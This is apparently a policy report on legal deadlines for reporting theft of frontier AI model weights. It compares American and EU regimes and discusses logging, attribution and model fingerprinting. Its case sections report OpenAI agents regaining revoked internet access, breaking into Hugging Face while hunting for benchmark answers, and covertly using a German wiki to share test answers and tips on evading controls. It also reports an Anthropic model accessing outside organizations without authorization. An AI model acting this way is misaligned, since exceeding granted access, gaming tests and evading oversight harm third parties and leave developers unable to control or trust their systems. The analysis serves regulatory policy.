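| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 185 days | 15% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 44 hours | All |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | All |

Suppose a law started its 72-hour reporting window only when a developer confirmed exfiltration. An intruder who began copying a one-terabyte file at 9 a.m. on Monday, at 100 megabits a second, would finish by about 7 a.m. on Tuesday. In the earlier example, investigators confirmed the copying at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The window would open about two days after the copying finished, and the report could arrive three days after that, too late to help stop the transfer.

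At 1 megabit a second, an intruder who began copying the file on January 1 would finish on April 3. If the developer confirmed the access on January 15 and cut the connection, 85% of the file would not have been copied. The developer could do this without the government's help. But if "exfiltration" meant a complete or usable copy, the developer would never have to report the incident, and the government wouldn't learn that someone capable of reaching frontier weights was active and might try another company next.

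A clock of this kind would never start if missing logs kept investigators from confirming the copying.

None of the six regimes requires confirmed copying in every case, because they all cover unauthorized access or evidence that falls short of proof. The exception in practice is copying by an insider with valid access. California comes closest to requiring confirmation in that case, since its clock depends on "discovering" the incident and the insider's access may not be an incident. The reasonable-belief triggers in the other American texts handle insiders better because the developer needs only good grounds to believe that the insider copied the weights, not proof.

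Legislators could close most of this gap by starting the reporting period when a developer has good reason to believe that its weights have reached a location it has not approved, whoever moved them. Investigators can often establish where files went, and they wouldn't have to decide whether an employee had exceeded their permission. This test would work only if the developer kept a list of approved locations.

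### Guidance on logging and evidence

The best-known early study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organization. In it, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues examined what it would take to protect weights from attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. The study identified 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company that Lahav runs. It also defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. The study focused mainly on preventing theft, and less on proving afterwards that it had happened.

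Companies and regulators have since built on this kind of work. Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels to describe how well it should protect its models. The European Code of Practice, published in 2025, requires signatories to protect their models from unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft throughout their lifecycle, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organization, lists protecting unreleased parameters and guarding against insiders among the code's security measures.

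Two measures in the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) would be particularly useful to investigators. Signatories should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. Investigators need this list of approved places to tell a theft from a routine transfer. The alerts could reveal copying as it happens, so investigators wouldn't have to reconstruct it months later from whatever logs remained. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same security objectives.

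The newest American guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards institute and the two security agencies published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.) Several of the practices would help with weight theft:

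- Developers should identify and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights.
- Any network access that an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway, which would give investigators one place to look for outgoing data.
- Developers should set criteria for what counts as an incident and how severe it is before one happens.
- They should also open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents.

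That last practice matters a great deal because a third of victims first learn of a breach from an outside party. The criteria would also help, because analysts who already know what counts as serious have less to debate during an incident.

The document has separate practices for securing monitoring tools and for collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. Hoefer summarizes the evidence duties as keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and writing a report afterwards. Tamper-resistant logs would address the problem of intruders who destroy records.

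However, the guidance is about models that misbehave, and it doesn't cover most thefts. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. A model copying its own weights to an outside server without being told to would be a control incident, but a hacker copying them would not. Nor would it count if a hacker tricked the model into copying them, because the instruction would have come from an adversary. The agencies leave such attacks to their older cybersecurity advice.

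Johnson reports that the guidance also warns developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor their models. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. If an AI monitor flags a theft and no person reads its message for a week, the statutes don't make clear whether the developer has learned of the theft for the purpose of reporting deadlines, since the usual legal rules count only what people know.

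According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. A company that followed this advice would create a dated record of what its executives knew, which would help a regulator work out when a reporting deadline began. The record would also help anyone suing the company, and Hoefer points out that candid incident reports are valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors for the same reason. A company might therefore write less down, which strengthens GovAI's case for safe harbors.

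More general advice on logs is easier to apply to theft. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately, so that they survive if an intruder takes over the machine that made them, and keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. A year of logs would cover all of a 122-day intrusion but only part of an average BRICKSTORM case. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice that CISA issued to federal agencies in August, which centers on whether an organization can use its logs when an attack comes. A developer could test this by asking its analysts to find out who made a particular transfer of weights six months ago, where the files went and who approved it.

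NIST's work on attacks against AI systems is at an earlier stage. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on the results of a workshop it held in May 2026, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties will probably take effect before that update is ready, so developers will have to decide for themselves which records they would need to prove or rule out a theft.

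## Reporting before the attacker or the model's role is known

A developer's logs can show that someone copied its weights without showing who did it. Even after investigators identify the thief, they may not know whether the stolen copy played a part in a later crime or accident. Both questions are called attribution, but they require different evidence. Investigators try to identify the thief using network records and what governments know about hacking groups. To link a later harm to the stolen copy, they have to recognize the model from the traces it left.

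### No regime requires a suspect

None of the six regimes makes the thief's identity a condition of reporting. Their definitions cover acts such as unauthorized access and exfiltration, and do not mention who performs them. California's four-item form has no entry for a suspect. The first European report must describe the chain of events, but its required contents do not include the culprit's identity.

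Moran's AI Incident Reporting bill in the U.S. House is the only one of the six that refers to an attacker. A report would have to include "any known or suspected threat actor", but only "to the extent known at the time of submission". A developer with no suspect could leave this out and file on time. If it identified the thief later, it would almost certainly have to send a supplemental report, which the bill requires for material information. The Secretary of Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which are usually better at identifying hackers than private companies are.

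The bill's near-miss category is a partial exception. It covers incidents that only luck prevented, and one of its examples of luck is "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". If a user could have downloaded the weights but didn't, the developer may have to judge the user's intent to decide whether this was a near miss. That is difficult if the developer doesn't know who the user was.

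### Where identity still matters

Whether access was unauthorized can depend on who was using the account. An engineer and an intruder with her password could leave the same entries in the storage log. To report an intruder, the developer has to rule out the engineer, but it doesn't have to identify the intruder.

AI agents can make it even harder to tell whether access was authorized. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training used login credentials to leave messages for one another on an internal software server, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI had given them the credentials to install software packages, and they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to leave the messages. If a credential issued for another task also let an agent open a folder of weights, the developer would have to decide whether the agent was authorized to open it, a question the state laws don't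 address.

The harm condition in California, New York and Illinois also requires a developer to have grounds to connect a particular injury to a particular stolen copy. Knowing who the thief is might help, for instance if police found the copy on the computer of the person who caused the injury, but it would not prove the connection.

The European Code of Practice's deadline also depends on when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not on when it identifies the attacker. If a stolen copy later contributes to a death, the signatory has to recognize the model as its own before it can be aware of that involvement. The theft and the death are probably separate incidents with separate deadlines, so a signatory that reported the theft in March might have to report the death in June.

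### Recognizing a stolen copy

The most reliable ways to tell whether one model is a copy or a descendant of another require the suspect model's weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models and correctly identified every pair that came from the same starting point. The tests still worked after long additional training. Under certain assumptions about how developers trained the models, an investigator can also set the false-alarm rate in advance.

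Usually the thief keeps the weights private, so investigators can at most send the suspect model questions and study its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models. The method found 80% to 90% of the models that descended from a given original, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have.

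An error rate of 5% to 10% among reported matches is tolerable when many of the models tested are related. The rate is much higher in a search for one stolen model. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. An investigator who used it to check 1,000 online services, one of which runs the stolen copy, would get about ten false matches and at most one true match.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect service gives the same answer, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a thief who expects this test can defeat it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods and bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful.

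Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output, are less helpful after a theft because the software that runs the model usually adds them as it chooses each word, and a thief can run the weights with different software. A developer could try to build the watermark into the weights instead. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source Language Models* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) evaluated existing ways of doing this and found that the watermarks did not reliably survive ordinary changes such as further training or compression.

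Even a correct match may not show that the stolen copy caused a harm. If the developer also sells access to the model, a paying customer may have caused it, so the developer would need to search its own records for the same requests. The match could also result from distillation rather than theft. Police investigating an injury may have only a fragment of the output, such as a piece of malware, and no running model to test.

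Developers therefore can't count on recognizing a stolen copy in time to meet a deadline of a few days, or at all. This is a serious weakness in the state laws, but it matters much less under the federal bills, which cover theft by itself.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker in July 2026

The best-documented case of delayed attribution at a frontier developer is OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The agents involved were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, rather than trying to steal weights, but the case shows how long two technically skilled companies took to establish who was responsible.

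The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network | OpenAI traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
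| July 8 | Agents regained access to the internet | OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The attacker and the model were unknown |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI did not yet connect the breach with its own models |
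| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems | OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role | |

Twelve days after the agents first accessed the internet in this episode, OpenAI concluded that they were probably responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's timeline starts the attack on July 9. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, and if the European code's five-day rule covers the breach, the report was due by July 25, 17 days after the agents first accessed the internet.

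Hugging Face disclosed a breach before it knew who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous agent system, with the "used LLM still not known". The company suggested that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an openly available model without safeguards. The attack turned out to have come mainly from an internal OpenAI prototype. The mistaken suggestion did little damage, because by July 16 Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability, begun replacing its credentials, advised users to replace theirs and reported the breach to law enforcement.

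The disclosure also appears to have helped identify the source. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials anyway, so the public disclosure may have saved time without being essential.

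Responders can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating activity because they recognize its source. This may have happened after the June 27 alert, when OpenAI's responders correctly traced the scanning to one of the company's own tests and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. A developer could make the same mistake if an employee's account copied weights at an odd hour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was.

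The incident also shows that recognizing a model by its fingerprint doesn't establish who controls the copy. OpenAI was running the attacking model, but if Hugging Face had recognized it as an unreleased OpenAI model on July 13, the obvious explanation would have been that someone had stolen it.

OpenAI kept refining its account of which models were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it clarified that the pre-release model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. In its August report, OpenAI named two models and attributed most of the activity to the prototype. A law that required the developer to determine the model's role before reporting could have delayed the first notice by weeks.

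### OpenAI's reports to the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach and also sent the European Commission a report about a second incident, in which its agents took over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. The agents used the site for about two months in spring 2026 to exchange test answers and advice on evading controls. Independent researchers published their findings on September 4.

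Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 7, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* noted that he did not disclose when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Commission's on-the-record confirmation is better evidence, but the conflict shows that outsiders can check very little.

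OpenAI has not disclosed when it learned about the wiki either. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Without knowing when OpenAI became aware and when it reported, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the report was on time.

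The legal basis of the report is also unclear, because nobody has said which obligation OpenAI was meeting (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). It might have been the general duty in the AI Act or one of the deadlines in the code, which OpenAI has signed. (Nolan attributes deadlines of two and 15 days to Article 55 of the Act, but they come from the code.) Anyone could edit the wiki, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so OpenAI may have reported as a precaution.

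OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that its models did not follow human intentions, but treated the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, a developer that made the same distinction might send the case to its alignment researchers, who may not know the reporting deadlines that its security team follows.

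In a third case, researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. The researchers may have been wrong, and even a confirmed attempt might not have been a serious incident. But the code also covers suspected involvement, so a developer that can't confirm its model's involvement may still have to report.

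In mid-September, OpenAI announced a framework for faster reporting of misalignment. It is a company policy, and in late November *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### Whether European duties reach unreleased models

The Hugging Face breach also opened a dispute about whether European reporting duties apply to unreleased models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before a company places them on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that exception applies to a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but did not.

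DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, takes the opposite view because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product that Europeans can use. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data. But the prototype carried out most of the breach. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month as the breach, so whether it was already out on the exact dates could matter. On this argument, the duty to report depends on which model the breach is attributed to.

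The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The Commission may soon have to take a clearer position. Its AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and has sent both companies formal information requests. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which described the cases as an investigation.

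The gap could be serious for weight theft because a developer's most capable model is an attractive target and is often unreleased. If the European duties begin only when a model reaches the market, the theft of an unreleased model might not be reportable under the Act. A developer could also dispute whether the code covers it. The American state laws avoid this problem because they also apply to unreleased models.

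### Whether a developer should wait for a suspect

A developer has good reason not to name a suspect quickly, because hackers sometimes plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but in October 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A developer that wrongly accused a foreign government of stealing its weights could cause a diplomatic dispute and send investigators in the wrong direction.

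The Olympic case is also a reason to report before identifying the attacker. If a developer had to be sure who the attacker was first, its report could arrive years after the theft. A government can warn other developers about a vulnerability without knowing who exploited it, and it may recognize a server address that the victim doesn't.

A second argument for waiting is that a report could harm the investigation. An intruder who learns that the developer has noticed may erase logs or copy the remaining files faster. This is a strong argument against an early public announcement but a weaker one against a confidential report, especially if the developer avoids sending it through a network the intruder may be watching. US securities law lets a company postpone public disclosure of a cyberattack if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security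 or public safety. The government can decide this only if it already knows about the attack.

Confidential reports can still leak, and Moran's bill increases this risk unnecessarily. Read literally, it requires a developer to name even a suspected attacker. When the Secretary informs Congress of a report, the notice goes to ten leaders and committee chairs. The Secretary might not have to include the suspect's name, but the bill doesn't forbid it. The bill's limits on using reports in court protect the developer, but not a person or country the developer wrongly named.

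The Secretary could reduce the danger through the bill's reporting guidelines. A first report could list what investigators had observed, such as the account, files, time and destination. Any theory about the culprit could go in a separate entry, with the supporting evidence and the developer's confidence in the theory. A developer with only a weak suspicion could write that it had not identified anyone.

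Hugging Face's experience supports this approach. The company accused nobody in its first notice, so it had no accusation to withdraw when the attack turned out to come from another company's test. Its longer technical account, dated July 27, needed a correction. Forlini reports that two days later, Hugging Face clarified that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked and that the agents had used an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers.

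## How long the reporting window should be

After a model's weights are stolen, a report can help officials look for the thief, protect other developers and prepare for misuse of the stolen model, though even an immediate report cannot get the weights back. The reporting window should end while a report can still help in these ways, but it should leave the developer enough time to learn something worth reporting.

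### What officials could do after one day, three days and two weeks

Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer's network through a flaw in widely used software and copies the weights to a server rented from a hosting company. The table shows what officials could still do if the developer's report reached them one day, three days or two weeks after the copying.

| Action | After one day | After three days | After two weeks |
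|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the server that holds the copy | Possible, if the thief has not moved the files | Unlikely to catch the only copy | Very unlikely |
| Preserve records at cloud and hosting companies | Most records still exist | The thief may have erased the server; most logs remain | Depends on how long each company keeps logs |
| Warn other developers about the method | Could prevent the next theft | Still useful | The intruder may already have tried it elsewhere |
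| Look for the thief or a buyer through intelligence sources | Useful | Useful | Useful, though early traces may be gone |
| Prepare defenses against misuse | Work can begin | Little lost | Some lost, but most of the work takes longer than two weeks anyway |

Records at hosting companies can disappear quickly, because a thief can cancel a rented server and companies delete logs on a schedule. Under the Stored Communications Act, US officials who do not yet have a court order can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90. A developer cannot require another company to do this. If the server is abroad, officials can use the round-the-clock contact points that countries maintain under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

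A theft at the security company FireEye best shows the value of warning others. In December 2020, FireEye disclosed that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defenses. It could not get the tools back, so it published more than 300 countermeasures against them. Five days later, it revealed that the hackers had spread through a tampered update to SolarWinds software, which about 18,000 customers had installed. That same day, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected products. The tampered updates had been circulating since March, so reporting the theft at all mattered much more than reporting it a few days sooner.

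Defenses take time to prepare. According to *The Washington Post*, the US National Security Agency had lost control of a tool for breaking into Windows computers by early 2017, and it warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and the WannaCry attack used it in May. The warning gave Windows users two months to install the fix before the attack, although many did not. If a stolen AI model were unusually good at finding flaws in industrial equipment, an early report could similarly give manufacturers time to prepare.

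The reporting window is only part of the total delay between an intrusion and the report. Suppose the clock starts when the developer discovers the intrusion, and the developer uses the full window. At the 14-day median dwell time that Mandiant found for all intrusions, cutting the window from 15 days to three would move the report from day 29 to day 17. At the 122-day median for espionage, the same cut would move it from day 137 to day 125, only 9% sooner. A shorter window therefore helps most when the developer already detects intruders quickly.

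### The case for a short window

A three-day reporting window is better than a two-week one only if some official responses lose value during the extra days. Preserving records and warning other developers clearly lose value with that delay. Preparing defenses loses much less, which weakens the argument for fast reporting when the theft is already months old.

The developer must also know enough by the third day for its report to be useful. It often will know enough, because officials can act on an account name, a server address or a description of the flaw without knowing who the thief is. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence in July 2026, they used details like these to connect their two investigations within a day.

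A short deadline helps only if officials act quickly on the report, and this is the weakest part of the case for one. The state laws require agencies to review developers' reports but set no deadline for the review. If a report arrives within 72 hours but sits unread for ten days, officials might as well have received it on day 13. The agencies also differ in what they can do. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to federal agencies, but it doesn't normally investigate foreign hackers itself.

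Finally, the law must make developers share information sooner than they otherwise would. A responsible developer might call the FBI and its competitors on the first day even if no law required it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But a deadline matters most when a company that has just lost its most valuable asset is trying to reassure customers and investors, and its lawyers are advising it to say nothing until the facts are clear.

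### Objections to reporting quickly

A developer with three days to report will send some reports that it would have dropped after two weeks of investigation. In the earlier probability example, the evidence put the chance of theft at 69%, so about three in ten reports based on such evidence would be false alarms. The UK's data protection regulator had this problem in 2018, soon after the GDPR's 72-hour rule took effect. It was receiving about 500 calls a week about possible breaches, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they had nothing to report.

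There are far fewer frontier developers than organizations that hold personal data, so an AI regulator could probably cope with a similar error rate. A false warning to other developers would do more harm, because they might take systems offline unnecessarily. Officials would need to say in the warning how uncertain the reporting developer is.

Another objection is that reporting distracts the people who are trying to remove the intruder. The state forms have four short items and would not take them long. The burden is heavier when several authorities want different information about the same incident. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents and seven more that had been proposed. A common form would reduce this work more than a longer deadline, which would only postpone it.

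Early reports also contain mistakes. In February 2024, hackers broke into Change Healthcare, a payments company owned by UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth told investors almost immediately that it suspected an attacker associated with a foreign state, but the attackers were a criminal ransomware group. However, waiting does not guarantee accuracy. Almost five months after the attack, Change Healthcare's report to the federal health department listed 500 people affected, which was a placeholder. By January 2025 the estimate was about 190 million.

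Intruders can target the reports too. In January 2024 an intruder got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it warned the plants that the intruder might have. A report on weight theft could be just as attractive, especially if it describes a flaw the developer has not yet fixed, which is more likely on day three than on day 15. The FRONTIER bill (*The Frontier Act*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would restrict reports to federal staff with a specific need to see them. But state attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports, and every additional copy would need protection.

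Criminals can use a reporting deadline against their victim. In November 2023 a ransomware group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, had not disclosed the attack within four business days, though the SEC rule setting that deadline was not yet in force. Someone who had stolen a model could threaten a developer that was late to report with a similar complaint.

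### Reporting in stages

Most of these objections apply to a detailed report and are much weaker against a brief first notice. A developer can write a brief notice in minutes, leave out any unfixed flaw, and correct the notice later.

The EU uses this approach in NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing. AI development is not a listed sector, though a developer that also sells cloud services may be covered. An organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with an initial assessment of the damage and any technical traces that could help others recognize the attack. Authorities can ask for updates in between,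 and a final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. If the incident is still going on then, the organization sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month of dealing with the incident.

NIS2 also requires the authorities to respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and to give advice if the organization asks for it. None of the six AI regimes has an equivalent requirement. According to NIS2's recitals, reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident.

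| Rule | First report | Later reports | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours | On request | One month after the notification, or after handling an ongoing incident |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a weight breach | At least every four weeks until resolved | Within 60 days of resolution |
| California | 15 days | Optional amendments | None |
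| Illinois | 72 hours | Optional amendments | None |
| FRONTIER bill | 72 hours | Amendments "as necessary" | None |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | 7 days at most | Required when material information becomes available | None |

The code published by the European Commission requires reports in stages, but the first report is long. Signatories must include seven of the nine categories of information in it, leaving only the root cause analysis and related monitoring data for later. They can match the level of detail to the severity of the incident. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, signatories may combine them in one report, but they must still meet the deadline for the first incident.

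If a signatory files its first report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 90, its updates are due by days 33, 61 and 89, and its final report by day 150.

It is hard to say when a signatory has resolved a weight theft. The code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer could argue that it met this standard by securing its network, even though the thief still had the model. The Commission could reply that the stolen copy remains a systemic risk, and the updates might then continue for years. A fixed date for a root cause report, such as 90 days after the first notice, would avoid this argument. The developer could then report separately on any later use of the copy.

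The state laws have the opposite problem. They make amendments optional, so a developer that sends a vague report on time has no duty under the reporting section to send a better one. Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives avoids this by requiring supplemental reports that cover steps to mitigate the risks. But its first report must contain a "detailed description", so it isn't really a brief notice either.

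A first notice of a weight theft could name a contact person and list the model's most dangerous known abilities, the time and destination of any suspected transfer, and whether the intruder might still have access. Developers should also have to preserve evidence. US defense contractors must already report cyber incidents within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, so that the Defense Department can decide whether to examine them. A similar duty would let an AI developer keep its first report short without losing the evidence that investigators need for the final report.

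### Where each number came from

None of the AI texts explains how its exact number of days was chosen. The record contains some reasons for reporting promptly, and several of the numbers appear to be taken from elsewhere.

California's SB 53 already had a 15-day deadline in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it. That version covered any unauthorized access to weights, whether or not it injured anyone. The committee's analysis said reporting was meant to ensure that officials track and address severe events "in a timely manner", but its summary of the bill gave no reason for the 15 days. Legislators later added the harm condition without changing the deadline. Two weeks might be a reasonable time to investigate a suspected theft, but it is harder to justify when someone has already died or been hurt.

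The 15-day window is also surprising because SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a 72-hour window. California may have borrowed the number from the EU's AI Act, which sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but that is a guess based on the matching numbers.

New York's original window very probably came from SB 1047. Both bills allowed 72 hours from learning of an incident or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and both listed theft, inadvertent release and "escape" of model weights. The governor's reference to a "determination" likely came from a rule of the state's Department of Financial Services, which will receive the AI reports. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of determining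 that they occurred.

New York's legislators held out for a shorter window than California's because they wanted public authorities "promptly informed". That doesn't explain why they chose three days instead of two or four. Illinois and the FRONTIER bill use the same three-day window with very similar wording.

Reporting deadlines of 72 hours are common largely because lawmakers compromised. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a 24-hour deadline for the GDPR, and the final law allowed 72. In 2021 a group of US senators proposed 24 hours for reporting cyber incidents. Congress settled on 72 hours the next year in CIRCIA and barred CISA from requiring those reports any sooner. Lawmakers in both cases were balancing speed against the burden on companies, without stolen AI models in mind.

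Three of the four European deadlines also come from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which allows two days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The AI Act sets the same three deadlines for high-risk systems, and the Code of Practice sets them for general-purpose models. Only the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is new. It makes sense for this deadline to be shorter than the one for a death, because a security team usually learns about an intrusion sooner than it can connect a model with a death. The code's recital on incident reporting explains why companies should collect information in advance, but not why they have five days to report a breach.

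Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, gives no reason for its seven-day window. PYMNTS reported that Moran called it an early-warning mechanism. A description of the bill on Capitol Releases cites the lack of any "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Both are reasons to require reporting, and early warning favors a short window. The extra days may be there because the bill also covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Testers may need a week to check whether a model has such an ability, whereas a stolen password is usually quicker to confirm. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore set a shorter window for weight theft alone.

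### Whether short deadlines work in other fields

Giving companies longer to report a breach does not necessarily make their reports more complete. The security company Redscan examined 181 breach reports that British businesses sent to the data protection regulator in the year before the GDPR took effect. The businesses waited an average of 21 days after discovering the breach, yet 91% of the reports lacked important information, such as the impact or the dates. Redscan had no comparison group, so its findings do not prove that a deadline improves reports.

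Companies still miss the 72-hour deadline, sometimes by weeks. In January 2019, Booking.com learned that criminals had obtained customers' data from hotels, but it reported the breach to the Dutch regulator 22 days late and was fined €475,000. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected. Because the extension is only one day, the main relief for companies would come from excluding lower-risk breaches.

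US securities filings show what companies do when they must disclose an incident before they know much about it. Soon after the SEC's four-day rule took effect in December 2023, several companies used the new form for incidents they had not yet found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to disclose such incidents under a different heading. The law firm Paul Hastings analyzed filings from roughly the first year and found that companies made 78% of their disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident. Fewer than 10% described the incident's material impact, and 42% of the companies filed more than once about the same incident. The rule apparently produced fast notices with little detail, followed by updates. Although this serves investors poorly when they are trying to value a company, it would work quite well for officials who need to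 preserve records.

India has one of the shortest general deadlines. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered companies to report 20 categories of incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The categories include suspicious activity affecting AI systems, so a theft of weights from servers in India would probably count. They also include targeted scanning of critical systems, which can happen constantly without doing any damage.

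Industry groups asked CERT-In to allow 72 hours, arguing that six hours would distract companies from dealing with the incident. CERT-In kept the deadline but explained that companies could send whatever information they had and add the rest within a reasonable time, so the six-hour report can be a short first notice. The same order requires companies to keep logs for 180 days, which makes the later reports easier to write.

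CERT-In recorded about 1.4 million incidents in 2021 and about the same number in 2022, when India's six-hour reporting rule took effect. These totals include incidents the agency tracked itself, so they don't measure how many companies complied, and CERT-In doesn't appear to publish how many reports arrive within six hours. The rule therefore shows that a government can demand very fast reports, but it provides little evidence that companies send them or that officials use them.

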